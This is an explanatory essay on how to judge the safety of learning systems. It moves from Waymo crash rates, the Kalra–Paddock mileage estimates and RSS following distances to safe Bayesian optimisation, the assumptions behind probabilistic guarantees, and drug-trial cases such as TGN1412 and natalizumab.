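A physician who checks a weekly sample of an AI's prescriptions learns how often it makes mistakes on average. Crash rates give the same kind of information about driverless cars, based on far more data. Engineers also limit single manoeuvres, for example by setting a minimum distance to the car ahead. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although their crash rate on city streets was far below that of human drivers.

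### Crashes per million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
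| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected over the same mileage at the human rate. Chance can affect such a small count, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, 8.8 crashes, would put Waymo 85% below the human rate.

The comparison includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. An official estimate is that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, used this general method for the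 first 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in July 2026. It found that automated cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers (Streetsblog USA, 2026). For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because police there record minor crashes differently.

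Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too little on them. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages, even though it found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can have a lower crash rate than the human average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

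The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymos were involved in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections 96% less often than human drivers, but in rear-end injury crashes only 48% less often. The Waymo was probably the car in front in many of these rear-end crashes, since the insurers' study found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

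Outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate unless it publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, but can compare only the mix of crash types.

### How many miles would prove a low death rate

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful test. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles such a test would need, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

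Their simplest calculation gives the same answer as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the benchmark, a fleet needs about

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

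Early in 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet probably passed 275 million miles in early July. But that mileage is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of the cars. The same method requires about 435 million miles if there has been one death and about 578 million if there have been two.

The national rate may also be too lenient a benchmark for a city fleet. NHTSA points out that urban streets are much safer than rural roads. If the human death rate in Waymo's cities were half the national rate, the required mileage would double.

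Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes longer. Let h be the human death rate per mile and r the fleet's true rate. To have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that r is lower, Kalra and Paddock require

n = r × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − r)².

If the fleet is 20% safer, this comes to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for a fleet of 100 cars. If it is 80% safer, the formula gives only 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and the expected number of deaths for the 80% safer fleet over 177 million miles is only 0.4.

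By an exact count, a fleet can pass the test at 578 million miles with up to two deaths, so one that is 80% safer has an 87% chance of passing. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that mileage by about the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock argued that companies could not collect enough miles before putting cars on the road for consumers, and so far they have been right. Waymo's miles come from cities where it runs a taxi service, so the public is already exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

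Changing the software weakens that evidence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that testing must start again after a single line of code changes, because the change might introduce a new fault. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. If a version drives 4 million miles a week for 11 weeks, it covers 44 million miles, less than a sixth of the 275 million.

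Starting from zero each time is probably too strict, since most of the software and the engineering behind it stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety similarly argues that road miles add to the confidence justified by earlier precautions. The contributor also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

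### A safe distance to the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed judging a car by its response to each situation instead. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

Suppose a car travels at speed v behind another at speed w. It has a response time ρ (rho), during which it may accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The minimum safe distance is

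d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance at the current speed before the car responds | 10.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the speed it has reached, 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
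| −w²/(2B) | Distance the front car covers while it brakes | −25.0 m |
| Total | Minimum safe distance | 43.2 m |

The rule combines several pessimistic assumptions: the front car brakes hard without warning, and the car behind is still speeding up when this happens and then brakes only half as hard. The resulting gap is about 43 metres, or just over two seconds.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², 24 metres is enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

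A car can be closer than the safe distance without having done anything wrong, since another driver may have cut in. RSS prescribes what the car must do next. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay where it is.

This rule provably prevents rear-end collisions, provided the gap is safe to begin with and the assumptions hold. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and whenever it does, the car still has just enough room to respond and brake. The car then either regains a safe gap or stops in time, so it never reaches a position behind another vehicle from which braking is too late. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a computer theorem prover that the rule prevents lengthwise collisions.

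RSS is meant only to ensure that a car never causes a crash and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It can't prevent every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. It had braked from 17 mph to less than 6, according to a company statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Under a rule like RSS's for areas with limited visibility, the question is whether 17 mph was already too fast beside that SUV.

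### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The formula takes the distance to the car ahead as known. If the car's measurement of the gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a gap that measures 43 metres is really shorter about half the time. To limit the chance of this to 0.1%, the car needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations:

43.2 + 3.09 × 2 ≈ 49 m.

This is the same kind of margin as in the dosing example. A limit of one in a million adds only another 3 metres, but the calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If the designer knew only the errors' mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality would require about 106 metres even for the 0.1% limit.

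A gap that is too short leads to a collision only if the front car also brakes very hard. A planner can instead limit the probability of the collision itself. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts where other road users might be, and estimates the chance that each path leads to a collision. It rejects every path above the limit and picks the best remaining one, for example the quickest.

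Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist and the road leaves room for 1.2 metres between them. If the planner's prediction of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a 0.1% limit on the probability of a collision requires a gap of 0.93 metres, so the car can pass. In gusty wind, the standard deviation might be 0.6 metres, which raises the required gap to 1.85 metres, and the car has to wait.

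The designer also has to decide whether the 0.1% limit covers the whole manoeuvre or each check of the gap. If overtaking takes three seconds and the planner checks the gap ten times a second, a 0.1% limit for the whole manoeuvre leaves about 0.003% for each check. In calm weather, the car must then leave the cyclist 1.2 metres, which uses all the available room. Dividing the limit this way is stricter than necessary if the errors at successive checks are nearly the same.

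A limit on collision probability applies equally to a gentle bump and a fatal impact, unless the designer sets a lower limit for fast collisions or those involving pedestrians. It can also rule out every path, because predictions become less certain further into the future and even standing still carries some risk in dense traffic. The car therefore needs a fallback for when no path meets the limit, such as the braking response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

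### Filters that override a learned driver

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS mainly breaks safety down into conditions that a car can check, rather than prescribing how to drive. Engineers can therefore leave the driving to a neural network and put a filter between it and the controls. If the network outputs a command to speed up when the gap is unsafe, the filter brakes instead.

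For each nearby vehicle, the filter calculates the highest acceleration that would be safe with respect to that vehicle, then applies the lowest of these values. If the automated car can safely accelerate at 1 m/s² behind the car ahead but must brake at 4 m/s² for a car merging from the right, it brakes at 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these requirements can't contradict one another. If the rules also required a car to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, the filter might have to brake and accelerate at once.

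The guarantee does not depend on how the network learned to drive, so the network can keep changing while the filter stays the same. In the 2026 paper *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a trusted policy similarly takes over from the learner, but the switch depends on predicted total harm instead of a distance.

A filter that overrides the learned driver can brake when it doesn't need to. Suppose a gap of 43 metres is enough and the measurement error is 2 metres. A filter that brakes whenever the measured gap is less than 49 metres will nearly always brake when the true gap is 46 metres. To trigger the filter in no more than 0.1% of measurements, the car has to stay about 55 metres back. Frequent overrides also leave the learned driver with little influence, as happened to the dose planner in Zhang and colleagues' insulin simulations.

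A filter protects only against the dangers its rules describe, so testers also expose cars to a range of traffic situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined such a test with an average-case one in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate.

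Both tests led to the same conclusion here, as one would expect for a system that drives badly. We can't infer from these results how often a system with an excellent crash rate would fail in particular situations. Passing is also limited evidence of safety, because developers can tune a car to the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

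### Where the learning happens

Robotaxis learn very little by trial and error on public roads. Developers train driving software mainly on recorded journeys and in simulation, then install a finished version in the cars. Waymo says it checks every candidate version against set criteria before release. On the road, a car follows its installed version and does not try smaller gaps to test whether they cause crashes.

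Developers use public roads mainly to collect recordings and run tests. In California, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.19 million, were driverless, according to a California State Assembly paper. Waymo's taxi service now covers that distance in about a week.

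The safe-exploration algorithms in the earlier sections therefore apply most directly in simulators, where they matter least because a crash injures nobody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one driving policy's crash rate accurately and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not model.

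On public roads, the exploratory decision is whether to release a new version or move to a new kind of road. This is like giving a new dose to a whole group of patients at once. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025 and later recalled 3,871 cars because of a fault in how they handled closed lanes.

California makes companies explore in stages. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars, and that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. This much testing can reveal major faults, but it is too little to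 establish that the average crash rate is low.

### What regulators ask for

European rules combine the two kinds of requirement. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires that in each situation the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also sets minimum following distances, such as about 27 metres at 60 km/h. RSS would require 33 metres with the values in the example above.

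The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires tests in particular traffic situations. It also suggests, as a guide, an average of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate.

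Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The first aim sets a higher standard than Waymo's comparison, which includes careless drivers. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, which can apply even when nobody gets hurt.

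In the United States, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which makes it possible to calculate average crash rates. NHTSA can also investigate a single kind of error, and companies recall cars to correct it. In California, rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let the agency restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

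### When a good average did not settle the matter

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. School authorities recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car started moving while a student was still crossing.

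The cause was a rule Waymo had programmed into its cars to avoid holding up buses, according to recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on. Like Cruise's pull-over rule, this rule was sensible in some situations but dangerous in others.

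Waymo reported no collisions and said that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars went past. A limit on collision probability might therefore have allowed the cars to pass if they detected nobody in the road. The law requires drivers to stop anyway, because a child may step out from behind the bus.

The problem could hardly have shown up in the crash statistics. The fleet had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even if one in ten of those 25 violations had injured a child, the total would have risen by two or three, and the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still have rounded to 82%.

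When Waymo announced a recall in December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but said that high standards meant recognising where the cars should do better (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

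The freeway ban had a similar history. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway sections at least 13 times. The company suspended freeway rides, updated the software and resumed them in July. Another 11 such incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

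On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury, and that a newspaper analysis of federal data showed Waymo's crash rate was falling. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

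The strongest argument against the ban is that passengers who switch to human-driven cars face a higher average risk. This assumes that Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on city streets. Waymo has not published a freeway comparison, and results from city streets can't show how its cars behave around road workers at freeway speed. The ban also left the city service running, so it kept most of the benefit that the statistics support.

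The ban has no end date. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo can continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

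## What a high-probability guarantee takes for granted

A guarantee that a decision is safe with 99% probability holds only under certain conditions. Its δ covers bad luck and its δ′ covers estimates that chance has thrown off, but neither covers a false assumption. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility results show that a learner can't do without assumptions altogether. In the dosing example, where the rule allows a dose of 0.40, the 1% limit depends on these:

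- The learner has a dose that is safe before it has any data.
- It knows how widely patients' responses vary.
- Its formula for harm has the right form.
- Harm can't rise faster than a known rate between similar doses or patients.
- The cost it measures is the harm that matters.
- It sees one patient's result before it treats the next.
- The drug will keep acting as it has so far.

### A safe first dose

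The first decision is made without data. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, it relies on an assumed upper bound on the mean harm h. A bound of 2 allowed a first dose of 0.28, but if that patient's h is really 4, the cost has about an 83% chance of exceeding the threshold. The algorithm can correct the mistake for later patients, but only after the first has been harmed.

### The size and shape of the noise

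The dose of 0.40 is based on a noise scale of 0.5. Suppose that responses vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.0. At this dose, the cost exceeds the threshold whenever the noise is above 1.52, which is now only one and a half standard deviations instead of three. At the "1%" dose, the cost therefore exceeds the threshold about 6.5% of the time. With the correct scale, the rule would have allowed a dose of only 0.25.

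Noise can also have the right standard deviation but the wrong distribution. Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values much more often than normally distributed noise does. For example, the last column of the table uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Tolerated δ | Permitted dose | Violations, normal noise as assumed | Violations, normal noise twice as wide | Violations, heavy-tailed noise |
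|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.12% | 6.5% | 0.67% |
| 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 0.38% |
| One in a million | 0.28 | Under one in 10 million | 0.43% | 0.14% |

At δ = 1%, the rule is conservative enough here to keep violations within the limit despite the noise's heavy tails. At δ = one in a million, violations are 1,400 times as common as the limit allows. Insulin pumps and automated cars need limits that small because they make so many decisions, so the shape of the noise matters most for them.

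Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown noise scale with an upper estimate from data. If ten patients' responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise is normal, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.82 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Using that estimate reduces the dose to 0.29. With 100 patients, the upper end is 0.57 and the dose is 0.37. But a severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among those 100, in which case the estimate won't reflect it.

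Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, bound the noise by drawing many random values from its distribution and taking the largest. With their settings, 71 draws are enough at the first step for at least 90% of future noise values to fall within the bound, and 171 are needed by step 200. The method works when the noise has heavy tails or depends on the action.

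In their simulation, a standard algorithm chose unsafe settings under heavy-tailed noise, while theirs did not. But they gave the standard algorithm a noise scale of 0.00001, when the true standard deviation was about 0.22 times the chosen setting. The wrong scale may therefore have contributed more to the failure than the heavy tails did.

The method also needs a way to sample the noise. Covering all but one in a million noise values would take 7.4 million draws at the first step. A computer can generate that many from a formula in seconds, but sampling the real variation between patients would require a patient for each draw.

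### The form of the model

In the earlier trial that raised the dose step by step, each milligram added 0.04 to the expected harm. Nine patients received 10 mg, and the next nine received 16.7 mg. Suppose that the body can clear only 12 mg, and that every milligram beyond this adds 0.2. The first nine results still fit a straight line, but the expected harm at 16.7 mg is about 1.4, above the limit of 1, so all of the next nine patients get too much. The trial's δ′ of 2.3% doesn't cover this, because the doctors calculated it assuming that harm rises in a straight line with the dose.

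A wrong model of how a car moves has the same effect. In the lane-keeping example, if a slippery road leaves 90% of the sideways deviation after each step instead of the expected 80%, the car exceeds the limit 4% of the time instead of 0.8%.

A model can predict well even when its confidence intervals are wrong, so a designer who checks only the accuracy of its predictions can miss the problem. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compares several statistical models of a simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. One popular family of models explained about 91% of the variation, but its intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time.

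### Rules of thumb in place of the theory

SafeOpt, the algorithm that expands a safe set outwards from a known safe setting, belongs to a field called safe Bayesian optimisation. Its confidence intervals extend β standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A commonly used theorem sets

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ′))),

where R is the noise scale and γ measures how much the data can reveal about the unknown function. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that measures how strongly the function varies.

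*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4. They infer that the original SafeOpt experiments did too. Using a rule of thumb removes the guarantee, and they tested whether it also makes the algorithm unsafe.

They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theory requires a β above 10. With β = 2, the interval missed part of the function in 27% of simulated data sets. They then ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. In the table, performance is the final choice's margin above the safety threshold divided by the best possible margin.

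| Version | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Theory, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Theory, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Theory, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

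The version with B = 2.5 was guaranteed to be unsafe in at most 1% of runs on each function. The average across functions was 0.86%, but on the worst function 13% of runs were unsafe. The limit for each function matters because an engineer has only one machine to tune, and it might be the worst case.

Choosing a very high B is safe but often stops the algorithm from learning anything. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a system. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. However, the early data come only from settings the algorithm already treats as safe, and the estimate has to hold for other settings too.

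A correct B is not enough if another part of the model is wrong. In a further test, Fiedler and colleagues ran the algorithm on the assumption that the function varied over distances four times as long as it did. They report unsafe choices in 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% for the worst function. The worst function's rate can't be lower than the overall rate, so at least one figure is wrong, but both are far above 1%.

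### How fast harm can rise

LoSBO, the last version in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal. It needs only a limit L on how fast the response can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. It treats a new setting as safe if

measured response − E − L × distance ≥ threshold.

If the measured response is 1.6, E is 0.1, L is 0.2 and the threshold is 1, every setting within 2.5 units is certain to be safe, provided the limits E and L are correct. But if L is really 0.5, the response 2.5 units away could be as low as 0.25.

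LoSBO was never unsafe in the tests, and it performed best. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown drug. They also point out that any trials used to estimate L would already have to be safe.

### Harm that the learner misses or sees too late

A learner can keep measured harm below the threshold and still cause harm that the measure leaves out. Attarwala describes how the hepatitis B drug fialuridine damaged the bone marrow and heart in animals but showed no sign of harming the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. In patients, mitochondrial damage probably caused the fatal liver failure. An algorithm that limited only the kinds of harm found in animals could have rated every dose as safe. Similarly, a limit on collision probability might have let Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

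Fialuridine also shows how late feedback can mislead. In a pilot study, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks, and the first examinations found no liver damage. If doctors had counted these as 43 safe outcomes, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 7% on the probability of liver damage. But in the later trial the damage took three months to appear, so the pilot results were almost no evidence of how likely it was. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B. It seemed to work for eight weeks, but from the twelfth week the animals lost weight and showed mitochondrial injury.

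If harm can appear late, the learner has to record a recent patient's outcome as unknown. Recording it as harmless narrows the confidence interval and raises the next dose.

### A drug that changes

Dragazis and Pacchiano's guarantee holds for any sequence of patients, but only if the link between measurements and harm stays the same. If a new batch of the drug is 50% stronger, the risk of exceeding the threshold at the old dose of 0.40 rises from 0.12% to about 9%. The algorithm weights old and new results equally, so a long record, such as 1,000 patients on the old batch, will make its estimates slow to reflect the change.

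### Guarantees that assume less

Some newer methods need neither a noise scale nor a correct model. They rely on conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how far a learner may move away from a policy that is already safe.

Suppose an established policy randomly gives 90% of patients a low dose and 10% a high dose. Among 100 patients, 2 of the 90 on the low dose and 2 of the 10 on the high dose have a toxic reaction. The learner is meant to use the high dose more often while keeping the overall risk of a toxic reaction at or below 10%. It can give the high-dose results more weight, as if more patients had received that dose. By this estimate, up to about 44% of patients could receive the high dose.

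That figure is too optimistic, because a learner that picks the boldest policy that looks safe tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore add an imaginary patient with the worst possible outcome and as much weight as the most heavily weighted real patient. In the example, this lowers the share on the high dose to 29%.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk then stays within the limit, apart from a small term that depends on how much a single result can change the choice of policy. The method still needs a safe starting policy, an upper bound on harm and a stable mix of patients. The limit applies to risk averaged over all patients, so people on the high dose in the example face an estimated risk of 20%, twice the limit. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is "less informative for individual decisions".

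*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) limits the share of unsafe attempts over a whole run, whatever the unknown safety function looks like. If the safety measurements are noisy, the method still requires a bound on the noise. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on this method and sets out its update rule. With a target of 5%, each violation raises the algorithm's caution by 0.95 of a step and each safe attempt lowers it by 0.05, so nineteen safe attempts cancel out one violation.

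This is again an average-case criterion. A trial of 100 patients could meet it with five violations. The algorithm also becomes more conservative only after a patient has received an unsafe dose. Both methods assume less about the drug, but they no longer protect each patient separately.

### The list applied to TGN1412

The TGN1412 team began with one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. If a statistician had set up the trial as a safe-exploration problem, that starting dose would have been the known safe action. The algorithm would have allowed it for the first man, and he would have become critically ill. Testing more monkeys would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of what monkeys tolerate.

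Other assumptions on the list also failed. The infusions were too close together for one man's reaction to inform the next man's dosing. Some cytokines, the signalling proteins behind the men's reaction, had risen moderately in the animals, but the team saw no clinical symptoms and did not treat the rise as a warning. The size of the noise hardly mattered, since all six men reacted alike.

Let q be the probability that one of the assumptions is false. Then, for a single decision,

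P(failure) ≤ q + δ + δ′.

A designer can make δ and δ′ as small as necessary by lowering the dose or collecting more data, but neither step changes q. The rate of severe incidents in European first-in-human trials, about one in 1,550, is a very rough estimate of how often such beliefs are dangerously wrong. For a first human dose, reducing δ from one in 100,000 to one in a million would therefore barely change the total risk. For a new type of drug like TGN1412, q is probably higher than average.

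### Why it still helps to state the assumptions

Doctors who judge a first dose by experience also rely on assumptions about animals, variation and timing, but they may never write these assumptions down for others to check. The document that described TGN1412 to investigators stated that the relevant receptor was identical in monkeys and humans. According to Attarwala, it cited no evidence for this claim, which later research contradicted. Because the claim was in writing, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence before the trial. An unwritten impression that monkeys are similar enough to humans would have been much harder to test.

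Stating an assumption also lets designers calculate the effect of getting it wrong. If they doubt the noise scale of 0.5, they can see that the risk might be 6.5% and decide whether to reduce the dose by more than a third as a precaution.

Stating an assumption explicitly helps only if someone can judge it. SafeOpt's norm bound is explicit, but engineers can't tell whether 10 is a reasonable value. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions, such as a maximum rate of change, that practitioners can interpret and relate to what they already know.

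A formal guarantee can also create false confidence, because people may remember the 99% and forget the conditions. Experienced staff can respond to a warning sign that the algorithm wasn't designed to track, such as a volunteer's sudden headache. Safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as sentinel dosing, are therefore still necessary.

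## The argument from catastrophe, premise by premise

Even a designer who trusts every assumption behind a guarantee may ask why each decision should have its own limit. The usual reason, which Dragazis and Pacchiano also give, is that a single unsafe decision can be catastrophic. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some single decisions do irreparable harm to one person.
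2. The learner can't tell in advance which decisions these are.
3. Average harm can stay within its limit while such harm occurs.
4. Gains elsewhere do not make up for it.
5. Therefore, each decision needs its own limit on the probability of harm.

### What the learner can know beforehand

The TGN1412 trial and the Cruise accident show that one decision can do irreparable harm. But many published limits concern milder harms. Early cancer trials accept a dose-limiting reaction in a fifth to a third of patients, so their limits can't rest on the idea that such a reaction must almost never happen. Liaw and Plaut observe that safety constraints capture irreparable errors when they allow no violations or almost none. The argument therefore supports a very low limit on death and permanent injury, but gives little support to a 30% limit on toxicity.

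Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows how little doctors may know about which patients will be harmed. The manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005, three months after approval, because three trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral infection of the brain. About a fifth of people with PML die, and 40% of the survivors have serious disabilities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the drug return in June 2006 under strict conditions. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* warned, "No one can predict who will get PML."

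A few years later, doctors could predict much more about which patients were at risk. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (Tur, Tintoré et al., 2013) lists three risk factors, which are antibodies to the virus, more than 24 infusions, and earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system. The estimated risk was 11.1 per 1,000 for patients with all three and below 0.09 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies, a difference of more than 120 times. But researchers learned this by studying patients who had already fallen ill, and a limit on each decision matters most before such data exist.

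The argument needs a learner that can estimate risks but can't identify the fatal case. A learner with no way to tell a cure from a poison, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, can't work out which actions meet a limit, so it can only refuse to act. If a decision is plainly harmless, such as the choice of a headline, the limit has no effect because every option meets it.

### An average over 114 patients

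Tur and colleagues sorted 114 natalizumab patients at a Barcelona hospital by their estimated risk of PML.

| Patients | Estimated risk per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1 |
| 32 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 0.56 |
| 60 | Below 0.09 |

The average risk is about 1.7 per 1,000. If the hospital had limited the average to 2 per 1,000, it would have met the limit, even though 35 patients faced more than twice that risk. Those 35 account for about 90% of the expected infections.

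One reply is to lower the limit on the average. Costs are never negative, so the total cost of the worst tenth of cases can't exceed the total cost of all cases. The average cost of the worst tenth is therefore at most ten times the overall mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the general rule that the average cost of the worst cases is at most the mean cost divided by their share of all cases. Keeping the mean at or below 2.5 is enough to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at or below 25.

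Limiting the mean harm works, but the limit becomes very strict when the harm is rare. Keeping the worst one in 10,000 episodes at or below 25 requires a mean of at most 0.0025. A policy that causes a trivial harm of 0.01 in every episode would fail, even if it never did anything worse. In Tetteh and Fleming's simulations, stricter constraints worked on some running tasks but failed on a navigation task.

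### Putting a price on death

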